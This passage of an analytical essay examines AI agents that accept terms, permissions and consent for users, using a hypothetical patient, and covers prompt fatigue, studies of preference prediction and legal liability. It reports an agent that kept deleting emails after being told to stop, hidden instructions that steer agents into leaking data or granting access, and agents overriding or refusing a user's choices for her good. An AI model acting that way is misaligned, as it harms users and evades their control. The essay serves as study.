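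Zhang and Xu also want the original authorisation to be explicit. The user should know which data she is exposing, for how long, which acts she is permitting and which will need a separate confirmation. Ana couldn't have known most of this before her agent had looked at the clinic's website. A practical version would work in two stages, with the agent first finding out what the clinic wants and then asking for permission to go on. (Their paper is mainly an economic model of who should control an agent's access to platforms, and they present these rules as possible designs, not results of the model.)

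All of these proposals assume that the agent will stop to ask. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. An instruction to ask is dependable only if separate software prevents the agent from acting until the user answers.

### How people answer when an agent asks

Most of the evidence on confirmation comes from programmers, because they were the first to use agents heavily. By default, Anthropic's coding agent used to ask before running commands, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate isn't alarming in itself.

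Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused an obviously dangerous command that replaced one permission request during an otherwise normal coding session. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check that it sells as part of the product, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to look bad. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been.

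The decline over the session looks like *habituation*, in which people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. But habituation doesn't fully explain why people approved the dangerous command, because more than four in five did so even early in the session.

People can also avoid approval requests altogether. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and gave it more autonomy as they gained experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request hadn't made clear what the command would do. Without automatic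 approval, users often had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

Many products offer an "always allow" button as a compromise. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do. The user grants this standing authorisation when they are most impatient. If Ana presses the button when her agent first asks to send the clinic a form, she may have allowed every later form.

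An agent that learns from its user's answers can make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. A model trained on Ana's approvals could therefore become very good at predicting what she clicks when she is tired. Refusals can mislead an agent too, because agents are designed to look for another route after one. If Ana refuses to share her recordings with a partner company, the agent might share the same information in a different form. It needs to know whether she objected to sharing the recordings themselves or the information in them.

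### Whether better prompts help

Permission prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send her auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks innocent, so nothing in the request shows the user that approving it would break her own rule.

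The team asked 80 volunteers to judge requests like this. Each saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
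| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to state the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing people more information helped a lot. Arranging it around the effect of the action may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the last two rows differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a drop of nearly 20 points to a rise of nearly 4. Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer, and people refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

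These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, even with the least detailed prompt. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and reviewing requests was their only task. Ana would see an unsafe request only occasionally, while doing something else, which is closer to the testers' situation. So the study is better evidence of which prompts work best than of how well any of them would work at home.

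In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of plans that the agent presented for approval as a whole, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often have rejected a plan because they wanted the work done differently, not because they saw a danger, but at least they seem to have read it. Ana's agent could likewise send her one message listing everything the clinic wants from her, instead of four separate prompts.

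### What a prompt is worth

The value of asking Ana for permission depends heavily on whether she reads the prompts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that her agent will accept something she would have refused, and that the mistake would cost her €40, making the expected loss €2. Suppose also that each interruption takes €0.50 worth of her time and attention. If she reads every prompt and catches every mistake, asking prevents an expected loss of €2 at a cost of €0.50, so the agent should ask.

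Now suppose she reads only one prompt in four. Asking then prevents only a quarter of the loss, which is €0.50, and costs €0.50. It breaks even. In general, asking is worthwhile if

*chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake × share of mistakes she catches > cost of the interruption.*

If Ana caught 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, each prompt would save her about €0.27, but the interruption would cost her €0.50, leaving her €0.23 worse off. If she refused about 76% of unsafe requests, as the volunteers with the best prompt did, each prompt would save her about €1.52. But those volunteers also refused about 14% of legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal cost Ana €5 in delay, that would reduce the saving by about €0.67 per prompt, and after the cost of the interruption she would be only about €0.35 ahead.

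The 5%, the €40 and the €0.50 are invented, and a real agent's error rate could be much higher or lower. The calculation also treats each prompt separately, so it understates the cost of asking if trivial prompts tire Ana and she misses more mistakes later. For example, a request with a 1% chance of a €4,000 mistake has an expected loss of €40. If she would catch 17% of such mistakes when fresh but only 5% after fifty prompts, the earlier prompts have raised her expected loss on this request by €4.80. An agent that asks about every cookie banner can therefore make Ana more likely to miss a mistake when it asks about her health data.

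The formula leaves out Ana's claim to decide. If her agent were certain to choose as she would, the chance of a mistake would be zero, so under the formula it would never ask her. That seems right for a cancellation policy. But the agent would also sign her up for the trial without asking, and even a perfect prediction of her choice isn't permission. Entering a larger figure for the harm of a mistake therefore wouldn't account for her claim. The formula also ignores losses to others, such as the friends whose phone numbers the clinic wants.

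Asking Ana doesn't automatically respect that claim, though. If she reads one prompt in four, three in four of her approvals are closer to acquiescence than to consent. The agent shouldn't ask her about the trial in the eleventh prompt of the day, with an "approve" button. A call with the researchers would be better, because she can't just click through it.

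## Whether AI agents decide as their users would

The less often Ana's agent asks her, the more it matters whether it decides as she would. Evidence on this is limited. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, the report of a workshop of thirty experts in March 2026, notes that researchers have not yet systematically examined AI agents from the standpoint of their users' security and privacy. Most existing studies are about sharing data, so they are more relevant to the clinic's requests for health data and contacts than to its terms of service or the device trial.

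### Predicting permission choices

Researchers first tried to predict such choices for phone apps. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work. One study found that people paid little attention to the permissions an app requested at installation and understood them poorly. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed assistants that learned users' profiles and recommended matching settings. Wijesekera and colleagues found that information about the context of a request made people's decisions substantially easier to predict.

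Those assistants worked with a short, fixed list of data types. An agent can't rely on such a list because it keeps meeting requests that nobody foresaw. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used a language model to handle such requests. They asked 203 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share their data with tools such as a calendar, a bank or a hospital booking service. For each item, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once.

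OpenAI's o3-mini predicted each participant's decisions from their background and their answers to other questions. It also received recommendations from a second model that looked for participants who had made similar choices. The combined system correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions. It granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had granted.

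Participants had granted 5,244 of the requests, so an assistant that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time. The system clearly did better. Its error rates imply a kappa of about 0.67, far above the −0.02 to 0.18 for relatives predicting decisions about strokes, although predicting whether someone will share their film preferences is presumably easier.

Most of the system's advantage came from people's earlier decisions. Without them, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than granting everything. Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

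The 85.1% covers only "always" and "never" answers. Wu and colleagues left out answers where participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which made up more than half of the answers about data the task needed. People probably have clearer preferences when they are ready to set a permanent rule, so the system would probably do worse on the requests Ana is unsure about.

The results of a newer study, *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), look much less encouraging. *PrivacySIM* reused answers from 1,000 people in five studies, including Wu and colleagues'. It gave nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, information about each person's experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy and, in some studies, demographics, but none of their earlier sharing decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of the answers correctly,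 while a simple predictor that had learned only which answers were most common got 48.8%. On questions about consulting a language model about one's health, the closest match to Ana's request (b), Gemini got 29.3% and the simple predictor 42.5%.

These scores are low partly because the models usually had to choose among four or five answers rather than two. Many of the wrong answers were also close, and Gemini's average rose to about 63% when the researchers accepted answers one step away on the five-point scales. The simple predictor also had the advantage of other answers to learn from.

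On the questions about agents' permissions from Wu and colleagues' study, Gemini scored 42.7% and the simple predictor 54.0%. Gemini's score is well below the 85% obtained with the same participants because the newer test included the "ask me next time" answers and withheld the person's history. Most importantly for Ana, the two studies agree that knowing a person's age, habits and general attitudes doesn't let a model beat a guess based on what most people do.

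#### Describing one's preferences

Perhaps Ana could tell her agent what she wants. Groschupp and colleagues tested this approach with 307 phone users in Britain and the US. The participants spent a median of about eight minutes describing, in their own words, how they felt about sharing information. They then made a total of 14,682 decisions about whether well-known Android apps could use things like their location, microphone or contacts.

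GPT-4o matched 66.5% of individual decisions without the person's description of themselves and 70.4% with it. An assistant that refused everything would have matched 56%. The description's effect varied widely between people, raising agreement by 55 percentage points for one participant and lowering it by 33 for another. Among the people whose descriptions lowered agreement most, some had described themselves as relaxed and then refused a lot, or the reverse. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions, which gave the model little information to predict from.

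Showing the model eight of a person's own decisions didn't help either. Agreement fell by about a point, and the model became more cautious. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that history helped, possibly because many of their participants gave the same answer throughout an area of life, such as entertainment, so a few examples revealed a lot.

#### Newer models

More capable models don't seem much better at deciding as their users would. In Groschupp and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of participants on 80% of the requests, GPT-4.1 on 86% and GPT-5 on 78%. In Flemings and Annavaram's tests, letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer changed its accuracy by less than one point, and larger models were barely better than smaller ones. Neither study covers models released since the spring of 2026, but if the main problem is that the model doesn't know enough about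 Ana, a more capable one will still have to guess.

### Why a high score can mislead

Suppose Ana would grant 80 of the next 100 requests and refuse 20. Here are three agents she might use:

| Agent | Refusals it gets wrong | Grants it gets wrong | Agreement with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% |
| Equally accurate on both | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% |
| Grants everything except ten requests she would refuse | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 90% |

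An agent that grants everything scores 80% and is wrong in every case where Ana would have refused. The agent with the highest score grants half of the requests she would refuse, while one of the agents that scored 80% grants only a fifth of them. If Ana cares most about data she can't get back, she should prefer the lower-scoring agent. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent consents as its user would. Studies also need to report how often the agent grants what the user would refuse, as Wu and colleagues do.

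Even an agent with a good score makes many mistakes if it decides often. If it agrees with Ana 90% of the time and makes 50 decisions a week, it gets an average of five wrong each week, or about 260 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a week without one is about 0.5%. To have an even chance of a perfect week, the agent would need to be right 98.6% of the time. Ana also doesn't know which decisions are wrong, and checking all fifty could be as much work as making them herself.

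One remedy is for the agent to decide only when it is confident. Wu and colleagues' system reached 94.4% accuracy this way, but it decided only 25.9% of the requests. Of Ana's 50 decisions each week, it would make 13 and send her the other 37. It would get about three decisions wrong each month.

Groschupp and colleagues instead required much more confidence to grant a request than to refuse it. GPT-4o then decided 64% of the requests and granted nothing that the user had refused, but about 30% of its decisions were refusals of something the user had allowed. That might be acceptable for advertising cookies, but Ana would soon get tired of a map app that had no access to her location.

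Average accuracy can also hide poor results for some users. Wu and colleagues' system made no errors for 12.7% of users, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users with the least accurate results, and for one person it was right only 49% of the time. That person was happy to share data in some areas of life but not in others, so what the system had learned in one area led to mistakes in the next. The system also did badly on some sensitive items, such as payment details, where it was right 59% of the time. Most of those mistakes were cautious ones, in which the system refused to share details that people were willing to share.

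### What agents do with banners, permissions and terms

The people in these studies answered questionnaires, but an agent usually encounters a consent request during another task and may respond in whatever way lets it continue.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on three kinds of cookie banner, with ten trials per model for each kind. The first sat at the bottom of the page, where a visitor could ignore it. Claude and Gemini accepted it every time, and GPT-4o never did. The second blocked the page until the visitor made a choice. Claude and Gemini again accepted every time, and GPT-4o accepted in eight trials. "Accept all" always took one click, while refusing required opening another menu, which none of the models did. The third banner used false urgency and inflated claims, and no model accepted it.

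Ten acceptances out of ten look more like a fixed habit than a judgment about what a particular user wants. These models are well over a year old, and their successors may behave differently. But the experiment shows why it isn't enough for a model to predict Ana's answers well. An agent that treats a banner as an obstacle may never use its prediction.

Sometimes the agent's designers have already made the choice. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) describes a research agent that looks for consent forms on websites to check them for GDPR breaches. Its designers gave it a fixed rule for dismissing cookie banners. It looks for a button that rejects or accepts everything and, if there isn't one, tries other ways to close the banner. That rule is sensible for a research tool, but an agent following it for Ana would make choices about her data without regard to her preferences, even if the underlying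 model understood them well.

Outsiders can also influence an agent's choice. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text on a web page can lead browser agents to authorise access that the user did not mention in the task. An agent's accuracy on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how it will behave on a page written to mislead it.

How much of this Ana can correct depends on the product. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, automatic checks by an AI model, and users couldn't always control those checks. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions they had given earlier, but few of the research systems did.

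When a service changes its terms, an agent may never evaluate the new version, which would leave no decision to compare with Ana's. *Anumati* points out that agents commonly call services and other agents through two protocols, and that neither protocol notifies an agent when a service's terms change or gives it a structured way to record that it has accepted the new ones.

### Manipulative design and unnecessary data

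Designers sometimes build a page to steer visitors towards a choice that suits the company. These *dark patterns* were made for people but can also work on agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to share its user's information for personalised advertising without asking her. The study compares agents with human users and examines whether human supervision changes the outcome. It might not change much, because the same design may fool the supervisor too.

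In the cookie experiment, the models resisted blatant pressure but often accepted ordinary banners, which suggests that ordinary banners are the greater danger. An agent that recognises an obvious trick may still choose the easiest option on a page, and many websites make accepting the easiest option.

Agents can also hand over more than a task requires without being manipulated. Groschupp and colleagues included six requests that they thought anyone should refuse, because granting access brought no apparent benefit or was unrelated to the app's purpose. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 each refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each refused three. Some models accepted a reason that merely sounded plausible. Six requests are too few to rank the models, but the differences suggest that Ana's choice of supplier could matter more than anything she tells the agent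 about herself.

People don't set a high standard here. A majority of participants refused four of the six requests, so the best models did better than the majority and the worst did worse. Wu and colleagues found similar carelessness. In a quarter of their questions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need. Participants shared these items about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed they were necessary, and still shared them 38% of the time when they correctly saw that they weren't.

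An agent that predicted Ana's choices perfectly might still give away too much. If the clinic told her that its partners needed her sleep recordings, she might well believe it and agree to share them, and the agent would agree too.

### What to compare the agent with

Whether an agent "decides as Ana would" depends on which version of Ana we mean. The six unnecessary requests show how much this matters. Participants made 981 decisions about them, and GPT-4o, with each person's description of her preferences, made the same decisions. Its score depends on the yardstick:

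| What the researchers compared GPT-4o with | Share of decisions that matched |
|---|---|
| Users' first answers | 55% |
| Users' first answers, adjusted for their later views where they had disagreed with the model (estimate) | 79% |
| The researchers' view that all six requests deserved a refusal | 87% |

An assistant that always refused all six would also have matched about 55% of users' first answers and scored 100% by the researchers' standard.

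Groschupp and colleagues estimate the model's overall success rate at 79% to 99%, depending on the kind of request. This estimate is generous because they count a decision as correct if it matched the user's first answer, and give the model another chance if it didn't. A request that the user and the model both granted by mistake therefore counts as a success.

#### Past clicks

Past clicks are easy to collect, and an agent can learn from them without bothering its user, but they partly reflect how websites were designed. Suppose Ana has accepted cookies on 200 websites where refusing took four clicks. An agent that has learned from this record will also accept them on a site where refusing takes one click, so the earlier manipulation will affect its choices even on sites that don't manipulate anyone. A test based on Ana's record will count this as correct.

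People's clicks can be poor evidence of their preferences even when nobody manipulates them. The four-second acceptances that Kadaboina recorded mainly showed that people wanted to get past the screen. Some of Groschupp and colleagues' participants also reported permissions they had granted on their own phones. Of 472 such permissions, participants allowed only 77% when asked in the study about the same app and the same kind of access. Their answers in the study may be less realistic because nothing depended on them, but they may also have been paying more attention.

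Yan's experiment raises a similar difficulty. An agent that learned from participants' approvals of excessive actions would approve the same actions, even though they went against the participants' instructions.

#### Stated preferences

One could instead compare the agent's choices with what Ana says she wants. But what people say about privacy often doesn't match what they do, which researchers call the *privacy paradox*. In Flemings and Annavaram's tests, information about a person's stated attitudes often helped models less than information about her experience with AI.

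That makes stated attitudes a poor guide to behaviour, but they may still be the right standard. Someone who says she wants to spend less time on her phone and then spends all evening on it may have meant what she said. If Ana uses an agent partly to stick to her own rules, she would want it to follow them even when she has broken them herself. But her statements may be too vague for this. If she says only that she cares about her privacy, the agent can't tell whether to send her recordings to a sleep laboratory.

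To find out whether a description of Ana helps an agent predict her decisions, researchers need to know how well the agent would do without it. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) compares a model's predictions based on a written portrait of each user with its predictions based only on standard privacy norms, such as collecting no more data than necessary.

#### Considered judgment

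The remaining option is what Ana would decide if she had the relevant facts and enough time. It is the hardest to measure, but I think it is the best standard for consent, because valid consent depends on understanding.

Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons and asked whether they agreed. In the 611 cases where the model had allowed what the participant had refused, or the reverse, participants sided with the model 49% of the time after reading its reasons. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's reasons were correct or merely persuasive, a problem that also affected the study of resuscitation choices.

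People accepted the model's decision in 60% of the cases where they had allowed a permission and the model had refused it, but in only 27% of the cases where they had refused it and the model had allowed it. This gap suggests that they weren't simply deferring to the model, because the two figures should be closer if fluent reasons alone had persuaded them. But people in a study about permissions may find it easier to agree with caution. A better test would give them the facts in neutral words and ask again without revealing the agent's decision.

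### Which decisions people would hand over

Wu and colleagues' answers also show how much people want to delegate. Anyone who chose "always share" or "never share" let the assistant settle future requests of that kind, while anyone who chose a one-time answer kept the decision. For data that the task needed, the answers varied by area of life:

| Area | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
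|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All eight areas | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

Even among people who named health as a privacy concern, 44.6% of the answers about health data were "always share." But the questions concerned things like fitness tracking and hospital bookings, where the tool needed the data to do its job, so the result doesn't show that people would let an agent share their records with a clinic's partners.

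Yan's participants were more reluctant to commit themselves and mostly chose "ask". One likely reason is that each rule had to cover a whole category, such as spending money or deleting things, and it's easier to say "always" to a calendar entry than to every purchase. So people who say they would like an agent to handle consent, as many of the festival visitors did, may have only some requests in mind. None of these studies covered arbitration clauses or medical trials.

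People also become warier when an assistant makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that 83% of participants granted at least one permanent permission when they considered only requests for necessary data. This fell to 74% when the assistant's requests for unnecessary data were included. Ana can become warier only if she notices the mistakes, which is less likely once she has stopped looking at the requests.

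Participants who knew and used AI more were more willing to share data, so such people may be the first to delegate consent. But Flemings and Annavaram found that people with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict. They suspect that models overestimate how willing some of these people are to share, because the models treat familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness.

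## What follows when the agent departs from the user's wishes

A model that overestimates how willing people are to share will sometimes grant permission its user would have refused, and the clinic may act on that permission in good faith. Whether the clinic then wronged Ana depends on whether the agent's acceptance released it from its duty to her. It also matters who is liable for the result.

Whether the click was valid and whether Ana or the clinic should pay are separate questions. A court can split a loss between two people, or move it months later to a third who can better afford it, but it can't do that with permission, because the clinic either had it or lacked it when it acted.

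Suppose the agent orders Ana a custom mouthguard that she never wanted. The clinic has no reason to doubt the order, and pays €300 to have the mouthguard made from the dental scans in her file. It may be fair for Ana to pay some or all of the €300, since she sent the agent and nobody else can use the mouthguard. But the clinic still may not put it in her mouth unless she agrees.

### The agent exceeds its scope

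Ana's instruction, "Enrol me", did not cover the brain-stimulation trial, so the agent exceeded its authority when it signed the consent form. The signature therefore didn't give the clinic permission to fit the device. If the clinic fits it in the honest belief that Ana signed, it wrongs her, though it may not deserve much blame. Similarly, someone who leaves a restaurant in a stranger's coat because it looks identical to his own had no right to take it and must give it back, but he isn't a thief.

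Who should bear the loss depends more on the circumstances. If the device gives Ana a week of headaches, the clinic should pay, because it could have asked her in person. But suppose the agent also books her a non-refundable hotel room near the clinic. The hotel can't ring every guest to check, whereas Ana could have told her agent not to spend anything. It seems fair that she should pay for the room, even though she authorised neither the room nor the trial.

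People who see the agent as a representative with limited authority would normally leave this loss with the hotel, unless Ana had given the hotel reason to think the agent was allowed to book rooms. That protects her better, but it also makes every booking by an agent less certain, and hotels might respond by refusing to deal with agents.

### It stays within scope but guesses wrongly

Suppose Ana tells her agent to pick a treatment plan under €40 a month that it thinks she would like. It picks one with video consultations, and she hates video calls. The clinic may charge her for the plan, because she left the choice to the agent and didn't make her authorisation conditional on a good choice. She also bears the loss, rather than the clinic, but she may have a complaint against the agent's supplier if the agent had years of her messages about hating video calls and ignored them.

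Mistakes about the limits of the instruction are harder to classify. Suppose Ana allowed her agent to share her recordings with sleep laboratories, and it mistook an advertising firm for one. Her permission covered only actual laboratories, so the firm has no permission and the agent has exceeded its scope without noticing, even though its mistake looks like a wrong guess. If she had said "share them with anyone you judge to be a laboratory", the scope would have included the agent's judgment, and the firm would have a better case.

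Most instructions don't make clear whether the user delegated the judgment itself or only authorized the agent to carry out the user's wishes. It would be sensible to assume that people delegate the judgment when they ask an agent to choose a price or plan, but not when a mistake would expose their health records. If an agent mistakes an advertising firm for a laboratory and gives it those records, the firm can hardly object to this assumption, since it knows it isn't a laboratory.

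### It overrides her for her own good

Now suppose Ana said "nothing experimental", and the agent entered her in the trial anyway because the device would probably help. This is worse than going beyond a vague instruction, since she had refused. Even if she then sleeps better, the clinic treated her without permission. Nobody has suffered a loss, so a rule that deals only with compensation would not apply.

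Her main complaint is against whoever built or trained the agent, because the supplier gave her a product that overrides its user's instructions when it disagrees with them. The clinic may never have known that she refused.

An agent can also override its user by refusing. Suppose Ana tells it to accept data sharing in return for a €5 discount, and it declines because it thinks the deal is bad. The clinic does her no wrong by respecting the refusal, because the refusal waived none of her claims. Ana has lost the discount and has been denied the right to decide for herself, even if she would have chosen badly. She can blame only the agent's supplier for both. The agent could have given her the same advice and let her decide.

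An agent that seems to override its user is sometimes carrying out an earlier instruction. Ana might tell her agent in the afternoon to block any subscription she tries to buy after midnight, then tell it at one in the morning to buy one. If the agent makes her wait until breakfast, it is doing what she asked, and the delay does her little harm. She couldn't use the same arrangement to make the clinic ignore her when she says "stop" during a session with the device, because she must be able to end the session at any time.

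### Ana changes her mind

On Monday, Ana authorises her agent to sign her up for a course on sleep habits. On Tuesday she decides against it but tells nobody, and on Wednesday the agent signs. If consent is a state of mind, hers ended on Tuesday, but if it is a communication, it still stood on Wednesday because she hadn't told anyone she was withdrawing it. The example of the parent who lends a car and falls asleep doesn't settle which view is right, because the parent only stopped thinking about the loan, whereas Ana decided against the course.

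Ana should pay for the course, because only she knew that she had changed her mind, and one message to her agent would have been enough. This holds whichever theory of consent is right.

If the user changes her mind after the agent has accepted, the effect depends on what it accepted. A contract is meant to survive a change of mind, since otherwise neither side could plan around it, but permission to touch someone is meant to end when that person changes her mind. A customer who gets up halfway through a massage ends the masseur's permission at once, but she may still owe the full fee.

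### The clinic misleads the agent

Suppose the clinic's website falsely states, in text that only software reads, that patients must join the trial to get treatment. Ana's agent relies on this and signs. Because the clinic got the signature by deception, the signature doesn't release it from any obligation, and the clinic should bear the whole loss. It can't defend itself by showing that Ana might have agreed anyway.

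An advertiser whose manipulative page leads an agent to accept data sharing gains no permission either. But the user may struggle to show a loss that a court would compensate, because the spread of her information cost her no money.

Rida expects European courts to keep applying mistake, fraud and duress, the familiar grounds for undoing consent. An interface that pushes the user to click might count as fraud. The EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive interfaces that materially impair a free and informed choice, and a breach could help to prove the fraud. Rida would keep the ordinary human consumer as the benchmark, but that works poorly for the hidden sentence, which no human would see. Courts could instead ask whether the clinic designed the page to get a "yes" that it couldn't have got honestly, whether a human or an agent was reading.

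An innocent clinic may also benefit from somebody else's deception. For example, a marketer who earns commission might plant instructions in an online review for agents to choose the clinic's most expensive plan. The marketer should pay, but Ana may never find out who it was. The loss then has to fall on her, the clinic or the agent's supplier, although none of them lied. If the review was honest and the agent misread it, the agent's choice is an ordinary wrong guess.

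### Undoing mistakes under American law

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted, lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with another party's electronic agent. It applies only if that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Once she learns of it, she must also:

- promptly tell the other party about the error and that she didn't intend to be bound;
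- take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if the other party asks her to;
- not have used it or benefited from it.

The rule helps someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page. It doesn't help if Ana's agent makes the mistake, because the official comments treat that as a system error. Nor does it help if she mistypes an instruction to her own agent, since the error has to happen while she is dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. She would be better protected if she made the same mistake with a shop's own assistant. If she asked it for 20 pillows instead of two and it placed the order without letting her check, she could probably cancel.

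The condition about benefits is strict as well. According to the comments, mere access to information can be a benefit that nobody can give back. Ana might therefore lose the right to cancel just by receiving a sleep report she hadn't meant to order.

Another paragraph of section 10 covers errors by machines as well as people. If the parties agreed to use a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Ana's agent and the clinic might agree, for example, to check each order against a signed statement of the agent's authority. If only the clinic skipped the check, Ana could arguably avoid an order that exceeded that authority. Few patients will have agreed on such a procedure with their clinic, but these agreements could become common if agents carried proof of their authority. *Authenticated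 Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes making every delegation verifiable, partly so that courts would less often have to work out what authority an agent appeared to have.

Section 10 leaves other errors to the parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake. It doesn't let firms exclude the law of mistake by agreement.

#### When the other side knew

Under that law, a person can usually get out of a contract she made by mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, seriously harmed her, and wasn't a risk she bore, and if the other side had reason to know about it. If Ana's agent orders forty mouthguards, the clinic should suspect a mistake, so it can't have them made and then claim that it relied on the order.

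Ana would have difficulty with the condition about risk, which says a person can bear the risk of a mistake if she knew her information was limited and treated it as sufficient. The clinic could say that this describes anyone who sends an agent to accept terms she hasn't read. That reply is fair for the contents of the terms, which Ana knew she didn't know, but weak for the mouthguards, because she had no reason to think the agent would order any.

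Other legal rules depend on what the counterparty knew, including UNCITRAL's optional rule on unexpected actions. Rida adds that under most European civil law, a representative's authority fails if the representative abuses it and the third party knows of the abuse.

What a clinic knows is unclear when software handles its orders. Its system might flag an order for forty mouthguards as unusual, yet fill it before any employee looks. If the law treats the acts of Ana's software as hers even though she never saw them, it seems fair to treat what the clinic's software detected as something the clinic knew. Otherwise, the patient alone would bear the risk when both sides automate.

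### Withdrawing from a purchase in Europe

European consumers often don't need to prove a mistake to cancel a purchase. Under the EU's *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)*, a consumer who buys something online or otherwise at a distance generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether Ana, her agent or nobody was at fault. If the trader didn't tell her about this right, she gets up to twelve more months.

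The exceptions affect most of what her agent might do at the clinic. The directive doesn't cover health care, so she couldn't use it to withdraw from the treatment. She also couldn't return goods made to her measurements, such as the mouthguard, or cancel a hotel booking for particular dates. She could normally withdraw from a subscription to a sleep-tracking app, though she might have to pay for the days she had used.

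A consumer can also lose the right by expressly agreeing that a service or download should start at once. Websites often ask for this with a tick box, and an agent may tick it to finish the task quickly. Ana would then lose her protection against a contract the agent accepted for her, because the agent also gave this second consent.

She also has to notice the purchase in time. She will see an unwanted parcel when it arrives, but she may not learn about an unwanted subscription until the first bill. If that bill comes after a free month, the 14-day withdrawal period has already ended. An agent that reports every contract the day it is made would help her more than a longer withdrawal period that she doesn't know has started.

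### The European model rules

The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that proposes legal reforms, published model rules on AI shopping assistants in May 2025. They aren't law. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that they separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from the contracts she makes with businesses through the assistant. Four articles bear on the departures described above:

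- Article 6 requires the supplier to let the consumer confirm contracts or object to them, or to opt out of this control entirely.
- Article 12 deals with suppliers' conflicts of interest.
- Article 15 requires the supplier to warn her if it becomes aware of a problematic trading partner.
- Article 22 limits the attribution of the assistant's actions to her if it departs from what she could reasonably expect.

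Article 22 would probably free Ana from the forty mouthguards. It wouldn't help her with the video consultations, because anyone who lets an assistant choose a plan can expect it to choose badly sometimes. It may not help with the arbitration clause either, because a sensible patient might have expected one.

At the institute's webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that such limits could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably, since the clinic may have done everything properly and still lose the contract. She also doubted that the rules really treat assistants as tools, as the institute intends, because some of their features resemble agency law. She seems right, because people consider what an employer could reasonably expect when deciding whether an employee's act counts as the employer's, but they don't apply that kind of test to tools.

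Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project at the same event but thought some of the obligations on suppliers might be too rigid. In November 2026 the Commission proposed its own binding rules in the Digital Fairness Act. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 would have consumers choose, when they first use an agent that can make contracts for them, whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, or none. They could change this choice at any time, and would keep their consumer rights even if they had chosen to confirm nothing.

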